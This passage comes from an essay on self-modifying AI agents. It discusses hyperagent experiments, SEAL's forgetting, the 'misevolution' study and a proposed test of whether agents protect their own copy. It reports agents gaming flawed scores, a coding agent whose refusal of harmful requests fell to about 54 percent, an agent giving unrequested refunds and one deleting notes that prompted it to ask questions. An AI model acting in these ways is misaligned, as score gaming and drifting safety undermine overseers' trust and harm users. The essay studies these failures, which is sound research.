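The initial instruction told the hyperagent only to modify any part of its code. The hyperagent also received the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. It could change its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and how often it called the language model. People supplied the language model, the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The programs ran in a sandbox with no general access to outside networks, and people oversaw the experiments.

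In one set of experiments, the hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, median accuracy on new papers had risen from zero to 71 percent, and the robotics score had risen from 0.060 to 0.372. Part of the gain in accuracy came from learning the required answer format, because the initial program scored zero only by failing to use it.

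The archive was again essential. In a version without it, each new hyperagent automatically replaced the last. Median accuracy on papers stayed at zero, and the robotics score reached only 0.116. The hyperagents could write their own methods for saving and comparing earlier versions, but nothing they wrote made up for the missing archive.

Zhang and colleagues report that some hyperagents started to keep track of their changes without being asked. One wrote code that saved every score and compared the average of the last five with the average of the previous five. Others stored notes about which versions had worked and what to try next.

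One series of notes is quite close to what Shah predicted. An earlier version of the program had judged papers with 61 percent accuracy and accepted 53 percent of them. Two rounds later, its accuracy was 52 percent and it accepted 94 percent. The hyperagent noted that a recent change had overcorrected, and rewrote its instructions with clearer reasons for rejecting a paper. If each figure came from 100 papers, chance could easily explain the drop in accuracy but not the much larger rise in acceptances, so the hyperagent was right that something had gone wrong.

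Hyperagents, which are programs that include a part for modifying themselves, got better at making improvements as they improved at their tasks. Zhang and colleagues took this part from hyperagents that had practised on tasks involving papers and robots, and used it to improve a program that graded solutions to mathematics problems. After 50 rounds the median gain was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with zero for the original version of the part. The researchers think the hyperagents' record-keeping helped, but they base this on reading the code.

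The hyperagent's record-keeping is the best evidence among these experiments that a system can be careful without being asked, and it supports Christiano's view that an effective reasoner will learn from its wrong predictions. But the hyperagent was tracking its score on a task, and people measured that score in a way it couldn't change. The record-keeping doesn't show that it would have protected the scoring or noticed a change to its own values. It also didn't have to decide whether to try changes on a copy, because the surrounding procedure always did so.

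Selection may also explain part of the result. The system tried many changes and chose parents partly by their scores, so a useful habit could spread even if no agent understood why it helped. The language model's training data also presumably included a lot of software that logs its own performance. Habits acquired in these ways could still make a system safer, but they are weaker evidence that a system will identify new dangers on its own.

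Other researchers have varied the same design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents partly by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Live-SWE-Agent is closer to the system Shah imagined, in which self-improvement is an ordinary part of doing a task.

### Forgetting earlier lessons

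SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, changes a language model's weights, whereas the systems described above change the code around a fixed model. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, and a training program then adjusts the weights using those notes. In some tasks the model also chooses training settings. The researchers supplied the training program and the questions that measured whether the notes had helped. They then trained the model to write more notes of the kind that had raised its score.

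The method worked well for single updates. Without the passage in view, the model answered about 33 percent of questions about it correctly after training on the passage alone and 47 percent after training on its own notes. But when the researchers applied one update after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Let *L*<sub>new</sub> be the loss on the new notes and *L*<sub>old</sub> the loss on an earlier passage. One small step of gradient descent on the new notes changes the old loss by about

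Δ*L*<sub>old</sub> ≈ −η ∇*L*<sub>old</sub>(*w*) · ∇*L*<sub>new</sub>(*w*)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. The step does not correct for this because it uses only the new notes.

The model could have guarded against forgetting by putting reminders of earlier passages in its notes. But the reward for good notes depended only on the new passage, so the model had no incentive to discover this precaution. The forgetting is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if keeping its knowledge were one of its goals. It does show that a system can make a series of successful changes to itself and lose something each time without any single test revealing the loss.

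People can detect this kind of forgetting by asking the system old questions again, but a loss of the ability to learn is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues point out that neural networks can lose this ability during long training, even without modifying themselves, while staying competent at what they already do.

### Safety that declines with experience

Another 2025 study, by Shuai Shao and colleagues, looked for harmful side effects in agents that improve with experience. They called these effects "misevolution" and examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. People had designed the improvement methods, and most of the tests compared how safely an agent behaved before and after using them.

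In one experiment, a coding agent that built up a memory of its earlier work went from refusing about 99 percent of harmful coding requests to refusing about 54 percent. It also carried out more of them. Its weights had not changed, so the decline came from what it had stored in memory and how it used those memories.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory of successes. In one of the study's examples, a customer-service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please customers and begins to offer them when nobody has asked, even though each entry in its memory may be accurate. Its behavior drifts without any decision to change its goals, as happened with the coding agent that deleted the notes that led it to ask questions.

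The researchers also told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, which restored some of the lost safety but not all of it. The agents could therefore use their memories more carefully when asked, which suggests that part of the problem was that they didn't see the need for care. This fits the commenter's prediction about systems that don't recognise when a change affects their values. However, these agents mostly followed an improvement method that somebody else had set up, so many of the changes barely count as self-modification by Shah's definition.

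### Whether the systems or the people were careful

In these experiments, people usually provided the precautions that Shah expected a system to think of. They kept the old versions, ran the new ones in a sandbox and decided what to measure. Sengupta's agent shares the work in a similar way, even when it does ordinary repairs. It writes its own tests for a software fault, but a fixed rule accepts a test only if it fails on the unrepaired program. The success of these arrangements is good news for protocol designers, but it doesn't show that an agent would create them itself.

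An agent's failure to make backups is also not evidence of carelessness when the archive already makes them. In the earlier invented figures, a sound change was worth 10, a trial used resources worth 1, and 2 percent of changes had a fault. Suppose the archive reduces the harm from a fault to 1, the value of the wasted round. Adopting a change at once is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1, or 9.78. Running a trial first that catches nine faults in ten lowers this to about 8.80. A perfectly calibrated agent would skip the trial, so an agent that breaks half its children in a sandbox might be much more careful with its only copy.

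The failures may also be weak evidence about stronger systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its changes with a model from 2024, and newer models are much better programmers. They would probably write fewer changes that leave a child agent unable to edit code. It is less clear that they would stop exploiting flawed scores, since finding an unexpected way to raise a score also takes skill. In both the marker case and Eurisko's, the agent scored extremely well by its own measure, so getting better at raising that measure wouldn't have fixed the problem.

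None of these experiments gave an agent control of the only working copy of itself and let it choose whether to back up that copy, test changes or undo them. Such an experiment would provide the evidence most needed to decide between Shah and the commenter. Researchers could give the coding agent the folder containing its own program and ask it to make the program faster, without mentioning backups or tests. The agent would have the tools for both, but using them would take time. Without telling the agent, the researchers would keep a copy of the folder and run everything in a sandbox.

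Researchers could then give the same agent a program almost identical to its own but belonging to somebody else. If it backed up and tested both programs equally often, good programming habits would be enough to explain its caution. If it took more care with its own, this would suggest it understood the special risk of changing itself. Some of the possible changes should affect the test step or the notes about the owner's wishes without being labeled as doing so, because the commenter expected a system to miss the danger of such changes.

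Ideally, the agent would be a model that had never learned rules about changing itself, but few researchers outside the large companies could train a capable one. Developers that already use AI in their own research could start more simply by counting how often their models test or back up a change to their own tools without being told to.
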